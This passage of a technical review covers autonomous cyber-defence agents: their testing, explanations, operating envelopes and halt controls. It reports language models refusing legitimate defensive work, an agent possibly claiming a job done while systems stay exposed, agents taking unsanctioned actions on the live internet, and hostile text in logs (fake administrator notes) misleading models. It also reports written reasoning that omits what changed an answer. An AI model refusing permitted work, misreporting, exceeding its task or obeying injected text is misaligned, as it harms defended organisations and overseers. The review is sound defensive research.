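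The language-model team was 104 times slower, but it needed under ten seconds per step, which is fast enough in service for an agent that decides every thirty seconds. The delay matters more in testing. At these speeds, the 30,000 clean episodes needed to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take the KEEP team one or two weeks on one machine, and the GPT-4o-mini team between two and four and a half years. The ranges depend on whether the reported times cover one episode or both.

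Language models have done better as attackers than as defenders. *COHORT* cites a 2023 study in which they matched or beat purpose-trained agents in NetSecGame without training on that simulator. The defensive result may therefore depend heavily on the model and set-up used. No published comparison on CAGE 4 appears to use the much stronger models of 2026.

Some researchers combine the two approaches. In *Ask the Expert*, a language model analyses recent failures during training and suggests how to treat each machine. Old suggestions expire. In *Large Language Model Integration with Reinforcement Learning to Augment Decision-Making* (2025), the model's recommendations also limit which actions the trained agent may choose once deployed. Using the language model only in training has a security advantage, because the deployed agent has no language model for an attacker to prompt.

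### Varying answers and invented readings

Trained policies can also act at random, as KEEP does, but engineers can reproduce their choices exactly. When Rice's team fixed KEEP's random seed, two different machines gave the same scores to the last printed digit. A language model draws each fragment of its answer from a set of probabilities, and a department that rents a model from a provider usually can't replay a run so precisely. The provider may also replace the model, which would invalidate earlier test runs.

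This variation can determine whether the agent acts at all. According to *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), GPT-5.4 refused legitimate security work in two or three runs out of five. A tester who tries such a request once has a roughly even chance of seeing no refusal.

Language models also generate statements that their input does not support. In Castro's experiments, the model sometimes attributed one defender's warning to another, misread how badly a network was compromised, or changed the meaning of an action. A trained policy can respond badly to a warning about network 3, but it does not first write that the warning was about network 4 and then act on that statement. If the agent keeps notes, the mistake can persist into later steps, because the model uses its own false statement as evidence.

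### Hostile instructions in the logs

Attackers control some of the text in the logs that record them. A web server logs the address a visitor requested, and a login system logs the username someone tried. An attacker can put a sentence meant for the language model in either one. The CAGE 2 defender receives 52 numbers instead of text, so an attacker could at most change which machines appear scanned or broken into.

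Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, measured how often hostile text in logs misleads a language model. They generated artificial logs, added such text to the malicious ones, and had GPT-4o-mini label each log, summarise it or recommend a response. They tested four kinds of text with no special defence and with three defences, using 120 malicious logs for each combination. Plain orders to ignore earlier instructions never got a malicious log labelled benign. Text that posed as a security administrator's note or imitated the log's formatting worked much better.

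On average, the attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time without a defence and 11.8% with the strongest defence, which limited the model to a few fixed answers. These averages include kinds of text that almost never work and that a competent attacker would not use, so the table shows the most successful kind of text for each task, first with no defence and then with whichever defence worked best.

| What the attacker achieves | No defence | Best defence tested |
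|---|---|---|
| The model labels a malicious log benign | 68% | 17% |
| The summary omits or plays down the attack | 96% | 35% |
| The model recommends no action | 39% | 20% |

Marking log fields as untrusted was the best defence when the task was labelling, filtering suspicious words was best for summaries, and fixed answers were best for recommendations.

The experiment used one older model that could not act on a network. It also tested only attempts to hide an attack. An attacker who wants an outage would try to make the agent isolate a healthy server, and the experiment did not measure how often that would work. Success rates also go out of date quickly. Pandey and Bhujang built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings, and it predicted that plain orders would get malicious logs labelled benign 92% of the time, when the real figure was zero.

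### Refusal

Developers train language models to decline requests that could help an attacker. Defenders use much of the same vocabulary, so the models sometimes decline their requests too. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request came from a defender with permission to do the work. A program searched the models' replies for typical refusal phrases, and the researchers counted outright refusals, deflections and unhelpfully vague answers together.

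Overall, the models refused 12.2% of requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The rate depended heavily on the task.

| Task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (closing weak settings before an attacker can use them) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. But a predictor that used only attack-related words and claims of authorisation did little better than guessing, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A predictor that used a numerical summary of the whole request scored 0.827. Refusals therefore seem to be related more to a request's general resemblance to harmful requests than to particular words.

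The models refused 21.8% of requests that stated authorisation, for example by mentioning being on the defending team, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. The rate was 50% for requests that also contained attack-related words, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten of these. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to treat such claims as suspect because attackers make them too. This matters for agents because their standing instructions usually state that they have permission to act.

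It is less certain whether the statement itself causes the refusals. When the researchers removed it from refused requests and tried again, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But if they resubmitted only refused requests, the rate could not have risen, and some requests might have succeeded the second time with the same wording. Resubmitting them unchanged would have shown how many.

The published rates are probably too high for the most-refused tasks. The program counted any reply containing "potentially malicious" as a refusal, and a useful malware report could contain that phrase. Three of the researchers read 200 replies and judged 35% to be refusals, while the program counted 50%. They therefore treat the published rates as upper bounds. The reported agreement implies that about 65% of the replies the program flagged were real refusals, as were 5% of those it did not flag. If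 those proportions held for every task, the true rates would be about 31% for system hardening and 26% for malware analysis.

When a language model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or do the work by hand, but an unattended agent's refusal goes to a program that needs an action to carry out. In Castro's set-up, a refusal would have left the agent idle for that step while the attacker carried on. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might even report the job complete while the system is still exposed. They base this on the nature of such agents and did not test any, but the mechanism is simple enough to take the warning seriously.

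This failure is hard to notice in advance because refusals depend on the task. During quiet months the agent mostly reads logs, which the models never refused to analyse. Refusals begin when the agent has to examine malware or secure a machine, so a year in shadow mode with few intrusions could miss the problem almost entirely. If an incident needs one malware request and one request to secure a machine, and refusals are independent, both succeed 37% of the time at the published rates and 51% at the corrected ones. Designers can make a refusal alert a person, but the software has to recognise the refusal first, and the program in Campbell's study disagreed with human readers on one reply in five.

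All three models date from 2024, and newer ones still refuse. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) gave eight later models security tests on harmless dummy websites that appeared under real web addresses. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every test, while Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 13% and Nemotron Super 3%. When the researchers placed the flawed pages inside real websites, where caution made more sense, both Claude models stopped refusing altogether. The tasks involved looking for ways to break in, so the rates are not comparable with Campbell's. Still, a department could get a very different refusal rate by changing models, so it should test refusals with its own requests.

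### Action beyond the task

A trained CAGE 2 defender can misuse Restore but is limited to 145 actions, whereas a language model with a command line or web access can combine steps in ways its designers never considered. In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one test. These agents were solving a security challenge, not defending a network, and one of the two models responsible, GPT-5.6 Sol, had its misuse filters switched off.

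That proportion therefore shows that some current models will exceed their task when they have the means, but not how often a defence agent would do so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded by calling for real-time oversight. Castro's defenders lacked the means to exceed their task because their software accepted only listed actions. This limit works equally well for a language model and a trained policy, but it removes some of the flexibility that makes language models attractive.

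### The UK government's tests

The British government has tried the most capable models in a role where mistakes do less harm. In June 2026, the Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* described a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations used these models to search published government code for weaknesses. They identified 407, including some that could have let an attacker bypass a login or run programs on a government service. Departments fixed all the critical ones, and the centre found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the weaknesses.

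Using the model cost £13,000, or about £32 per finding, excluding staff time. Some of the weaknesses were already known and covered by other safeguards. The account gives no figure for false alarms, so it does not show how much checking each genuine finding required.

People did a lot of that checking. One team put each body of code through six stages in which agents challenged one another's conclusions, and a team member then checked every line. Another team ran conventional scanners first and had the models investigate the results. The centre concluded that the structure around the models mattered more than the choice of model, and that agents produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them.

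An autonomous defender could not rely on the same checking, because a false alarm that leads to isolation stops a service before anyone has reviewed the alarm. A false finding in code only wastes an analyst's time. The tests are good evidence that language models can help departments find weaknesses before attackers do, but they did not involve responding to a live intrusion. The same is true of AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, which describes a two-week search for faulty settings in the institute's own cloud systems. The coordination centre's next phase will again look for weaknesses, adding more departments and unpublished code.

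## Explaining what the agent did and why

When an agent isolates a payroll server, its developer wants to know whether the decision reveals a fault in the agent's training, inputs or reward. The operator on duty has to decide whether to reverse the isolation, and mostly needs the evidence of a compromise and an idea of the harm if that evidence is wrong. An auditor who reviews the incident weeks later needs an account that agrees with the records and states what the agent could not observe at the time. The head of payroll needs to know which payments have stopped, when they will resume, and whether the same thing could happen on payday.

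One explanation rarely suits all of these people. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) describes a project in Britain's ARCD programme that separated the mathematical outputs useful to machine-learning researchers from the dashboards that cyber analysts need. The project also found that following an incident step by step requires a different design from reconstructing it afterwards.

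### Past actions, policies and predictions

The auditor is asking about one action, and the answer might be that the agent isolated the server because of an unusual login and a large outgoing transfer. The developer may want an explanation of the whole policy, for instance that the agent isolates any server that sends out a lot of data soon after an unusual login. Answering the head of payroll's question about payday requires predicting what the agent will do in conditions it may never have encountered. Preventing a rare failure depends on such predictions, but most explanation methods for cyber agents cover past actions or the policy's general patterns.

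Even a readable account of the policy is hard to get. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports an attempt to train a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can read, to imitate a defending agent. The tree could not fully represent the policy because its inputs referred to particular machines, while the agent's graph neural network applies the same rule to any machine.

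A decision tree that imitates the agent more closely could still mislead. If the agent makes one in 1,000 of its decisions during restorations from backup, a tree that agrees with it on 99.9% of all decisions could be wrong about every one of those.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reports what determined the action, and plausible if its reader finds it convincing. Suppose the agent isolated the payroll server because its nightly backup looked like data theft, and there was also a login from abroad during the backup. "Isolated because of a login from abroad" would be a plausible but false explanation. The operator would probably leave the server isolated, and the developer would work on how the agent handles logins instead of how it tells backups from data theft.

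To test whether an explanation is faithful, testers change the factor it names, leave everything else alone, and see whether the agent's action changes. In this example, the agent would still choose isolation if the foreign login were deleted from its input, so the explanation must be wrong. Asking analysts whether an explanation makes sense measures only its plausibility, because analysts do not know what happened inside the agent.

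### A worked case with three alerts

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the credit for a result among the inputs that produced it. Suppose an agent can receive three alerts about a machine: an unusual login, a large outgoing transfer, and a program the machine has never run before. All three arrive, and the agent isolates the machine. Testers then run the agent's policy on every combination of alerts.

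| Alerts present | Probability of isolation |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Login | 8% |
| Transfer | 20% |
| New program | 2% |
| Login and transfer | 80% |
| Login and new program | 14% |
| Transfer and new program | 26% |
| All three | 92% |

The Shapley value of alert $i$ is its average contribution over every order in which the alerts could arrive:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

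$N$ is the set of all $n$ alerts, $S$ is a set of alerts that have already arrived, and $v(S)$ is the probability of isolation with only those alerts present. Three alerts can arrive in six orders. The login comes first in two of them and raises the probability by 6 percentage points each time. In one order it follows only the transfer and adds 60 points, and in another it follows only the new program and adds 12. In the remaining two it comes last and adds 66 each time. The average is (6 + 6 + 60 + 12 + 66 + 66) / 6 = 36 points. The same calculation gives 48 points for the transfer and 6 for the new program. The three values add up to the whole rise of 90 points, from 2% to 92%.

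According to the table, the probability without the login would have been 26%, because the login and the transfer have most of their effect when they occur together. An operator might instead subtract the login's Shapley value and infer 92 − 36 = 56%, but that value is the login's share of the credit and does not predict what the probability would be without that alert.

The values also depend on the starting point of the comparison. On a server that makes a large transfer every night, the natural starting point is the 20% row, where the transfer is already present. The login then receives 63 points, the new program 9, and the transfer none. Both calculations are correct for the same policy and decision, so an explanation that omits its starting point is incomplete.

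Three alerts have only eight combinations, but the 52 numbers that a CAGE 2 defender receives have more than four million billion, even if each number can only be present or absent. Practical tools therefore estimate the values from a sample of combinations. Many of the combinations could never occur on a real network, and the policy's response to them may be almost arbitrary.

### What drives the CAGE 2 defenders

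In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) applied Shapley values to defenders they trained for CAGE 2, to check that the agents were defending the network and had not found an unintended way to score well. They sorted the inputs into three groups: the attacker's access to each machine, the attacker's scans, and whether the defender's previous action had worked. They also used ablation, which involves hiding one group of inputs, running the agent again and measuring how far its score falls.

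Hiding the attacker's access cut the average score of the defender trained against Meander from about −18 to −781. Hiding the scans cut it to about −45. Two other defenders, trained against B-line, also relied on knowing whether their last action had worked. Without that information, one defender's losses about doubled and the other's about tripled. The Shapley values ranked access first and scans second for all the defenders.

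The results support the claim that the agents' actions depend heavily on the access inputs, but not Foley and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the agents are aware that they need to remove attackers. A policy that restored the wrong server at every sign of an intruder would depend on those inputs just as heavily. Ablation also gives a neural network inputs unlike any in its training, so part of the fall in score may come from erratic responses to them. The averages can also hide rare failures. Hiding the scans had comparatively little effect on the average score of one of the B-line defenders, but its score fell as low as −812 in some episodes.

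In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied agents' actions rather than their inputs. They ran the first- and third-placed CAGE 2 entries for 9,000 episodes each and recorded the true state of every machine before each action. Both agents usually cleared an intruder within one or two steps, and their decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately.

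Remove works only on a machine where the attacker has ordinary user access. The records also show that about 56% of the winner's actions were Removes, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on such a machine, so fewer than one Remove in 200 could have achieved anything. The agent's score does not reflect this, because the competition has no penalty for Remove. It would matter more to a department, because a live agent that behaved this way would send pointless commands to its machines in more than half of all turns.

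Both agents also used Restore heavily, and 65–70% of their Restores were on machines where the attacker had only user access. Claypoole and colleagues argue that Remove would have worked equally well there without the penalty. If so, about two in three Restores would have interrupted users without improving security.

Counting an agent's actions reliably shows what it did, but not why it made any particular choice. The counts apply only to the attackers and network in the test.

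### Explanation during training

Both studies examined agents that had already been trained. In *Unveiling the Black Box*, Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025) followed attacking agents in CyberBattleSim while they learned. Their framework has two layers. The strategic layer tracks when an agent stops trying new actions and starts to repeat those that have worked, and how this changes between phases of an attack. The tactical layer tracks the agent's estimate of the future reward from each action, how wrong each estimate is, and which past experiences the agent reuses for learning.

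The framework let Goel and colleagues find a fault that the usual training graphs did not reveal. Many developers train an agent most often on the experiences it predicted worst, expecting it to learn faster. In large networks this technique could make learning worse, but the agents' total reward did not show the problem. A developer could use the framework to spot a bad training run and stop it early. Goel and colleagues expect it to work for defenders too, but they tested it only on attackers, and it explains how a policy formed more than why the agent took a given action.

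Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, make explanation part of the training itself. Their defender turns logs into a graph of which processes started which programs and opened which connections. One network estimates how far the attack has progressed, and the policy then picks a response. An explanation module finds a small part of the graph that is enough to support the estimate, the moments that influenced it most, and the features to which the chosen action is most sensitive. The training objective, with simpler symbols, is

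$$J' = J - 0.1\,\lVert \phi_{\text{policy}}-\phi_{\text{evidence}}\rVert^2 + 0.05\,C$$

$J$ is the ordinary objective. The middle term penalises the policy for relying on features that the evidence does not support. $C$ is a confidence score for the explanation, which rises when the selected evidence is complete, concentrated in time and consistent with the policy's sensitivities.

They ran simulated attacks on a test network and compared this agent with an otherwise similar one whose explanations came only after training.

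| Measure | Explained afterwards | Explained during training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks stopped before a critical stage | 84.7% | 89.6% |
| Explanation confidence | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Fidelity | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Share of the graph needed to explain a decision | 0.46 | 0.31 |

The rise in confidence is weak evidence, because training rewarded the agent for that score. When the confidence term was left out, the score fell to 0.74, while the accuracy of the attack-stage estimates barely changed. Fidelity is more informative because the objective does not reward it directly. It measures how far the model's confidence in its prediction drops when testers remove the evidence given in the explanation.

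Phan and Bauschert claim that the explanations capture what actually caused the predictions. The improvement in fidelity from 0.62 to 0.79 suggests that the named evidence matters more than before, but it does not show what else matters. The average over ten runs also does not show how fidelity changes in unusual conditions, and the success rate does not count services that the agent interrupted unnecessarily.

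### A causal map and an escalation score

Explanations can also restrict what an agent does. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a system called C-MADF, which handles an alert in four stages:

1. Software searches historical logs for cause-and-effect relationships, using statistical tests of which variables remain linked once others are held fixed.
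2. It combines these with a prepared list of investigation stages to make a map of permitted steps. For example, the agent cannot go straight from a first alert to containment without collecting evidence.
3. Two policies choose among the permitted actions. Training rewards one for stopping threats and the other for opposing disruption that the evidence does not justify.
4. The system calculates an Explainability-Transparency Score (ETS). If the score is too low, or the two policies disagree too much, a person decides.

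The score is a weighted average of three parts, each between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{ETS} = w_1\,\text{clarity} + w_2\,\text{completeness} + w_3\,\text{confidence}$$

Clarity is high when a few inputs dominate the decision and small changes to the input do not alter the preferred action. Completeness depends partly on how many similar situations the agent's training included. Confidence depends on how strongly the first policy favours its action and how closely the second policy agrees.

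Including familiarity with the situation helps the system notice unusual conditions, but in a weighted average, high scores on the other parts can offset low familiarity. Suppose the three parts have equal weight, and during the year-end payroll run completeness drops to 0.1 while clarity and confidence are both 0.95. The ETS is then 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.6 the agent would act alone in a situation it hardly knows. A separate minimum for familiarity would prevent this.

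Zhang and colleagues tested the system on CICIoT2023, a public set of labelled traffic from internet-connected devices. It caught 96.1% of attacks and wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless cases, compared with 8.4–11.2% for three published detectors. The false-alarm rate rose to 59.4% without the causal model and to 21.2% without the cautious policy. These large differences suggest that both parts help reduce false alarms on this dataset.

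But the task was to label recorded traffic as attack or harmless, so no isolation had any effect on a network. The published rates imply that about 85% of the test cases were attacks. If those published rates held in the earlier example of ten compromises in a million host-days, fewer than one isolation in 1,800 would be correct.

The test of the score is weaker than the test of the detector. Zhang and colleagues report that scores are higher when the policies agree, as expected, since the score is partly calculated from that agreement. They also chose the score's weights to match reliability targets built from the same benchmark's labels, although they checked the result on separate data.

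They also prove that if each step has at most a probability $\rho$ of breaking the true causal order, the expected number of such errors in $T$ steps is at most $\rho T$. With $\rho = 0.001$ and 20 steps, the bound is 0.02 errors per investigation. The theorem assumes a value for $\rho$ and doesn't include a way to measure it. If the historical logs contain no year-end run, the causal model may be least accurate on the night of that run, when a wrong isolation would do the most harm.

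### Dashboards and tests on people

In the ARCD programme, the dashboard project displayed the agents' actions on a network diagram, and the user could step through an incident or review it afterwards. To explain why an agent had acted, the project combined replays of the scenario, Shapley values, and a breakdown of the reward into its parts. Evaluations with users found that people also needed to see the context of an action and the possible remedies. A list of influential inputs does not help an operator who wants to know what else the agent could have done.

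Another project recorded the activity of individual neurons and found which ones mattered for each action. It could partly reconstruct the agent's representation of the network's state. It also found that the later neurons discarded observations that were unimportant to the policy. This is worrying for rare conditions, because a neural network would learn to discard facts that almost never affected the reward in training.

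Explanations may also help an attacker. Revell describes research on how someone could use a model's explanations to reconstruct its training data, which for a government network might include details of its users and machines. Scrambling some features and adding meaningless ones raised the attacker's reconstruction error by about 33% on average. That result was provisional, and any such measure may also make the explanation less useful to its intended users.

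Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1* (2023) reports that, by October 2023, the programme's explanations let users understand a "surface level reason" for an action. This is a modest claim from the programme's own lead contractor. Little published evidence shows more than this, because hardly anyone has tested these explanations on the people who would use them.

| Work | How it assessed the explanations | Tests with people |
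|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | Compared Shapley values with the effect of hiding inputs | None reported |
| Claypoole and colleagues | No quality score; counted actions and their effects | None reported |
| Goel and colleagues | Compared learning patterns across two training algorithms | Not yet carried out |
| Phan and Bauschert | Removed the named evidence; measured confidence and size | None reported |
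| Zhang and colleagues | Compared a score with benchmark labels and policy agreement | Left to future work |
| Revell | Anecdotal and user-based evaluation | Yes, but without published figures |

A useful experiment would give operators a mixture of correct and mistaken isolations, only some of them with explanations. The explanations would be worth having if they led operators to reverse more of the mistakes without reversing more of the correct decisions. A rise in user satisfaction alone could mean that people had become more willing to accept every decision. Revell adds that evaluators should rate an explanation separately from the agent's performance. Users may give a poor rating to an accurate explanation of a foolish action, even though it is what the developer most needs.

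### A language model's written reasons

A language-model agent can write its reasons in plain English, but this does not necessarily remove the difficulty, because the model generates those reasons in the same way as any other text and nothing guarantees that they match the process that selected the action. When the model in Castro's experiments attributed one defender's warning to another, someone reading only the written reason would not have noticed.

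Researchers can test a model's written reasoning by adding something to the prompt that may influence its answer, then checking whether the reasoning mentions it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. These were exam questions and early-2025 models, so the figures do not carry over directly to a current defence agent, but they show that fluent reasoning can omit something that changed the answer.

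The same test would suit a defensive agent. Testers could put a note such as "maintenance approved" in a log that an attacker could write to, and see whether the agent drops its plan to isolate the machine. If the agent drops the plan but its written reason mentions only normal traffic levels, an auditor relying on that reason would miss the attack on the agent.

Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, use the language model only to write the report. A separate trained policy chooses the action, an explanation module extracts the evidence, and the model turns that evidence into a summary, a timeline and a reason for the response. The system then splits the draft into individual claims and calculates

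$$F = \frac{\text{claims that match the evidence}}{\text{all claims in the report}}$$

If $F$ is too low, the model rewrites the report. In tests on a realistic enterprise network, the method raised $F$ from 0.68 to 0.92, so unsupported claims fell from about one in three to one in twelve. The share of timeline events whose times matched the evidence rose from 0.60 to 0.88.

Phan and colleagues call $F$ a faithfulness score, but it compares the report only with the extracted evidence. If the explanation module attributes the isolation to the foreign login when the backup caused it, a report that repeats the mistake still scores 1. The score also doesn't measure omissions, so a report with ten supported claims scores 1 even if it leaves out that the server was running a backup. Phan and colleagues cite work by Kramer and colleagues in which unsupervised language-model summaries of incidents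 often left out key details and introduced errors. Checking for omissions would require a list of facts that every report must include, such as scheduled jobs and recent changes on the machine.

### Explanation and rare conditions

An accurate explanation of an agent's decision can miss how the agent behaves in unfamiliar conditions, which weakens the argument that people can trust it there once they understand why it acts. Suppose two agents have the probabilities in the table for the three-alert example, but the second also isolates any payroll server with 97% probability whenever the year-end run is active. On an ordinary February night, the run is inactive in both the decision and every comparison in the Shapley calculation. The two agents therefore receive identical, accurate explanations, even though the second is very likely to stop the payroll in December.

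Even a fully faithful explanation of one action does not show how the policy behaves in other situations, and collecting more explanations from ordinary nights does not help. If an auditor reviews 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and finds a sound reason for each, the 3/n rule limits the share of unsound decisions to about 1 in 1,000. The year-end run could fall entirely within that share.

Explanations also tend to be least reliable in rare situations and under attack, when they would matter most. Analysts fit imitation trees and set comparison points using common situations, because those make up nearly all the data. Goel and colleagues cite research in which people manipulated methods that work by altering inputs, including the popular tools SHAP and LIME, to produce misleading explanations. An attacker who wants an agent to fail has an obvious reason to do the same.

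An alternative to explaining opaque policies is to build readable ones. If the policy is a decision tree with 40 possible outcomes, a reviewer can read all 40 and find every one that isolates a payroll server, including those for conditions the agent has never met. Explanations of single actions cannot provide this coverage. However, the reviewer still has to realise that a year-end payroll run would meet the tree's test for a "large transfer". And if a neural network produces the alerts that the tree uses, that part of the system remains opaque.

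Readable models may also perform worse. One ARCD project combined a neural network with logical rules that users could query. The interface worked well, but the model was poor at identifying malicious insiders, partly because their behaviour overlapped with that of honest staff. This single result on a difficult detection task does not show that a readable defender must be weak. Frazer-Nash lists an 18-month project to build trained defenders with behaviour and causal explanations that operators and planners could readily understand, but it was still under way in October 2023.

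Causal structure offers a more limited assurance. C-MADF's map applies in every situation, so a rule that the agent must collect evidence before it contains a machine also holds during the year-end run. The rule cannot ensure that the agent interprets the evidence correctly, since the backup traffic would still look like theft after a second inspection.

Another ARCD project predicted behaviour directly by training a second neural network to forecast which user and which machine an attacking agent would target. The forecasts generally identified the right branch of the computer network, but exact machines became harder to predict as networks grew. An advantage of forecasts is that testers can check them against what the agent does next. A model that forecasts a defending agent's actions could be useful in the same way, provided that testers score it separately on unusual conditions so that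 ordinary ones do not dominate the average.

The best-supported use of explanation so far is debugging. Before training their defenders, Foley and colleagues diagrammed how the two scripted attackers behave and noticed that the attackers' first four moves differ. An earlier controller for identifying the attacker had misidentified the Meander attacker every time at that stage. A simple rule based on the diagrams identified both attackers correctly in 1,000 episodes. The gain depended partly on the competition having two known attackers, but it came from understanding a mechanism and testing the improvement.

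A developer can use the three-alert explanation in the same way. Because it gives the outgoing transfer a large share of the credit, the developer can list occasions when big transfers are harmless, such as backups, system migrations and the year-end run. The explanation does not show how the agent behaves on these occasions, so testers can make them more common in the simulator and use importance sampling to estimate how often the agent would wrongly isolate the payroll server.

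## Limiting what the agent may do and keeping a person able to stop it

A department can limit the damage an agent can do, even in conditions where it could not test or explain the agent's behaviour beforehand. If the agent's account has no permission to isolate the payroll server, no misleading alert or flaw in the agent's policy can make it do so. A reviewer can check that permission without examining the neural network. The check must also cover indirect routes, because an agent that can disable the network switch in front of the server, or lock the account that payroll runs under, can still stop payroll.

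Limits on quantity work in the same way. Suppose a faulty software update makes all 2,700 of a department's machines look compromised. An agent with unlimited authority might isolate them all. If separate software lets it hold no more than 20 machines in isolation at once, the other 2,680 stay online, regardless of how likely the faulty update was. The drawback is that in a real outbreak the agent needs a person's help from the twenty-first machine onwards. An attacker who can forge alerts might also use up the allowance on healthy machines first.

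### The operating envelope

Carmakers describe the roads, speeds and weather in which a car may drive itself as its operational design domain. Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, adapt this idea to cyber defence. Their operating envelope is

$$\mathrm{ODD}_{\mathrm{sec}} \subseteq \mathcal{A}\times\mathcal{T}\times\mathcal{D}\times\mathcal{P}$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of asset classes, $\mathcal{T}$ the time windows, $\mathcal{D}$ the levels of data sensitivity and $\mathcal{P}$ the possible responses. The right-hand side contains every combination of the four, and the envelope contains only the combinations that the organisation has authorised. With four asset classes, three kinds of time window, three sensitivity levels and seven responses, there are 252 combinations, which people could review one by one. The researchers give an example for a company's security operations centre.

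| Dimension | Within the agent's authority | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | Devices outside live services; accounts confined to a test area | Live administrative roles; customer-facing services |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved periods with few changes | Maintenance, migration, deployment and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
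| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policy across several organisations |

This envelope keeps the agent away from most of what a public service depends on. That greatly limits wrongful containment there, but it leaves people to defend the most important systems. A department could write a more detailed envelope that, for example, lets the agent isolate laptops at any time but a file server only at night. The formula allows such a rule, but four separate lists like those in the table cannot express it.

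SecODD also allows exceptions that depend on the situation. For example, it might temporarily let the agent isolate a live server when there is a severe sign of ransomware and a recent check shows that the security software is intact. The formal definition is unclear about this, because it applies the exception test only to combinations already inside the envelope, whereas the example allows one that the envelope forbids. The exception is also risky, because an attacker who can imitate ransomware could widen the agent's authority and then provoke it into causing an outage.

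### Control states and the chance of an override

The envelope determines which actions the agent may take, and a control state determines how much it may do without a person.

| State | What the agent may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $s_0$, advisory | Propose an action for a person to approve | A playbook waiting for an analyst's sign-off |
| $s_1$, reversible automated | Act alone if staff can undo the action within a time budget, $\tau_R$ | Quarantining one machine for a few minutes |
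| $s_2$, high-impact automated | Act on authority given beforehand, with compulsory review afterwards | Freezing the account that a critical program runs under |
| $s_3$, halt | Nothing beyond a minimal set of low-risk functions | A suspended agent |

Alarms, overrides and failed updates can move the agent from one state to another, so an organisation can reduce the agent's authority in steps. For instance, if the record of planned maintenance is out of date, the agent goes back to only giving advice.

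To measure human oversight, Kang and colleagues define an intervention probability:

$$P_{\mathrm{int}}(s_i,t)=\Pr[\text{qualified override within }\tau_O \mid s_i,t]$$

This is the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within the deadline $\tau_O$, given the control state $s_i$ and the time $t$. An organisation would estimate it from logs of how quickly staff acknowledge requests, tests of the override channel, and records of who is on call. For example, a department might have a qualified person on duty for 95% of the night, a channel that works in 98% of tests, and staff who respond in time on 90% of occasions. If these are independent, the probability is 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90, or about 84%, so nobody could stop the agent in time on roughly one occasion in six.

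The deadline for overriding the agent matters as much as the probability of meeting it. A five-minute override may be quick enough for a clerk's laptop, but an ambulance service could miss several emergency calls in that time.

### Rollback and halt

SecODD requires a rehearsed rollback for every reversible action and a documented fallback for every high-impact one. The rollback plan must list what has to be true before the rollback starts, which systems depend on one another, the order of recovery, and how staff will confirm that it worked. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent may not take that action until a retest succeeds.

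Rehearsals have the same statistical limits as other tests. After twenty successful rehearsals of a rollback, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is still 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 rehearsals without a failure, and few departments will rehearse the recovery of a decades-old benefits system that many times.

SecODD also times a recovery from the start of the rollback, which leaves out the part of the outage before it. If an agent wrongly isolates a server at midnight, nobody notices until six, and reconnection takes four minutes, the rollback meets a five-minute budget despite a six-hour outage. A department could make each isolation expire after half an hour unless a person renews it. This would shorten outages caused by unnoticed mistakes, but it would also reconnect a compromised machine if nobody renewed the isolation.

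Even a quick rollback reverses only the technical change and cannot undo harm such as a missed emergency call. An agent's authority should therefore depend on whether the department can remedy the effects of an action, as well as whether it can undo the command.

An operator must have at least two independent ways to suspend the agent, because a mistake by the agent may cut one of them off, as the faulty update did in the McAfee outage. The switch to the halted state must also reduce the agent's permissions. Halting the agent does not undo its earlier actions. If it has isolated 20 servers, they stay isolated, and if the attack is real, the staff now have to fight it without the agent.

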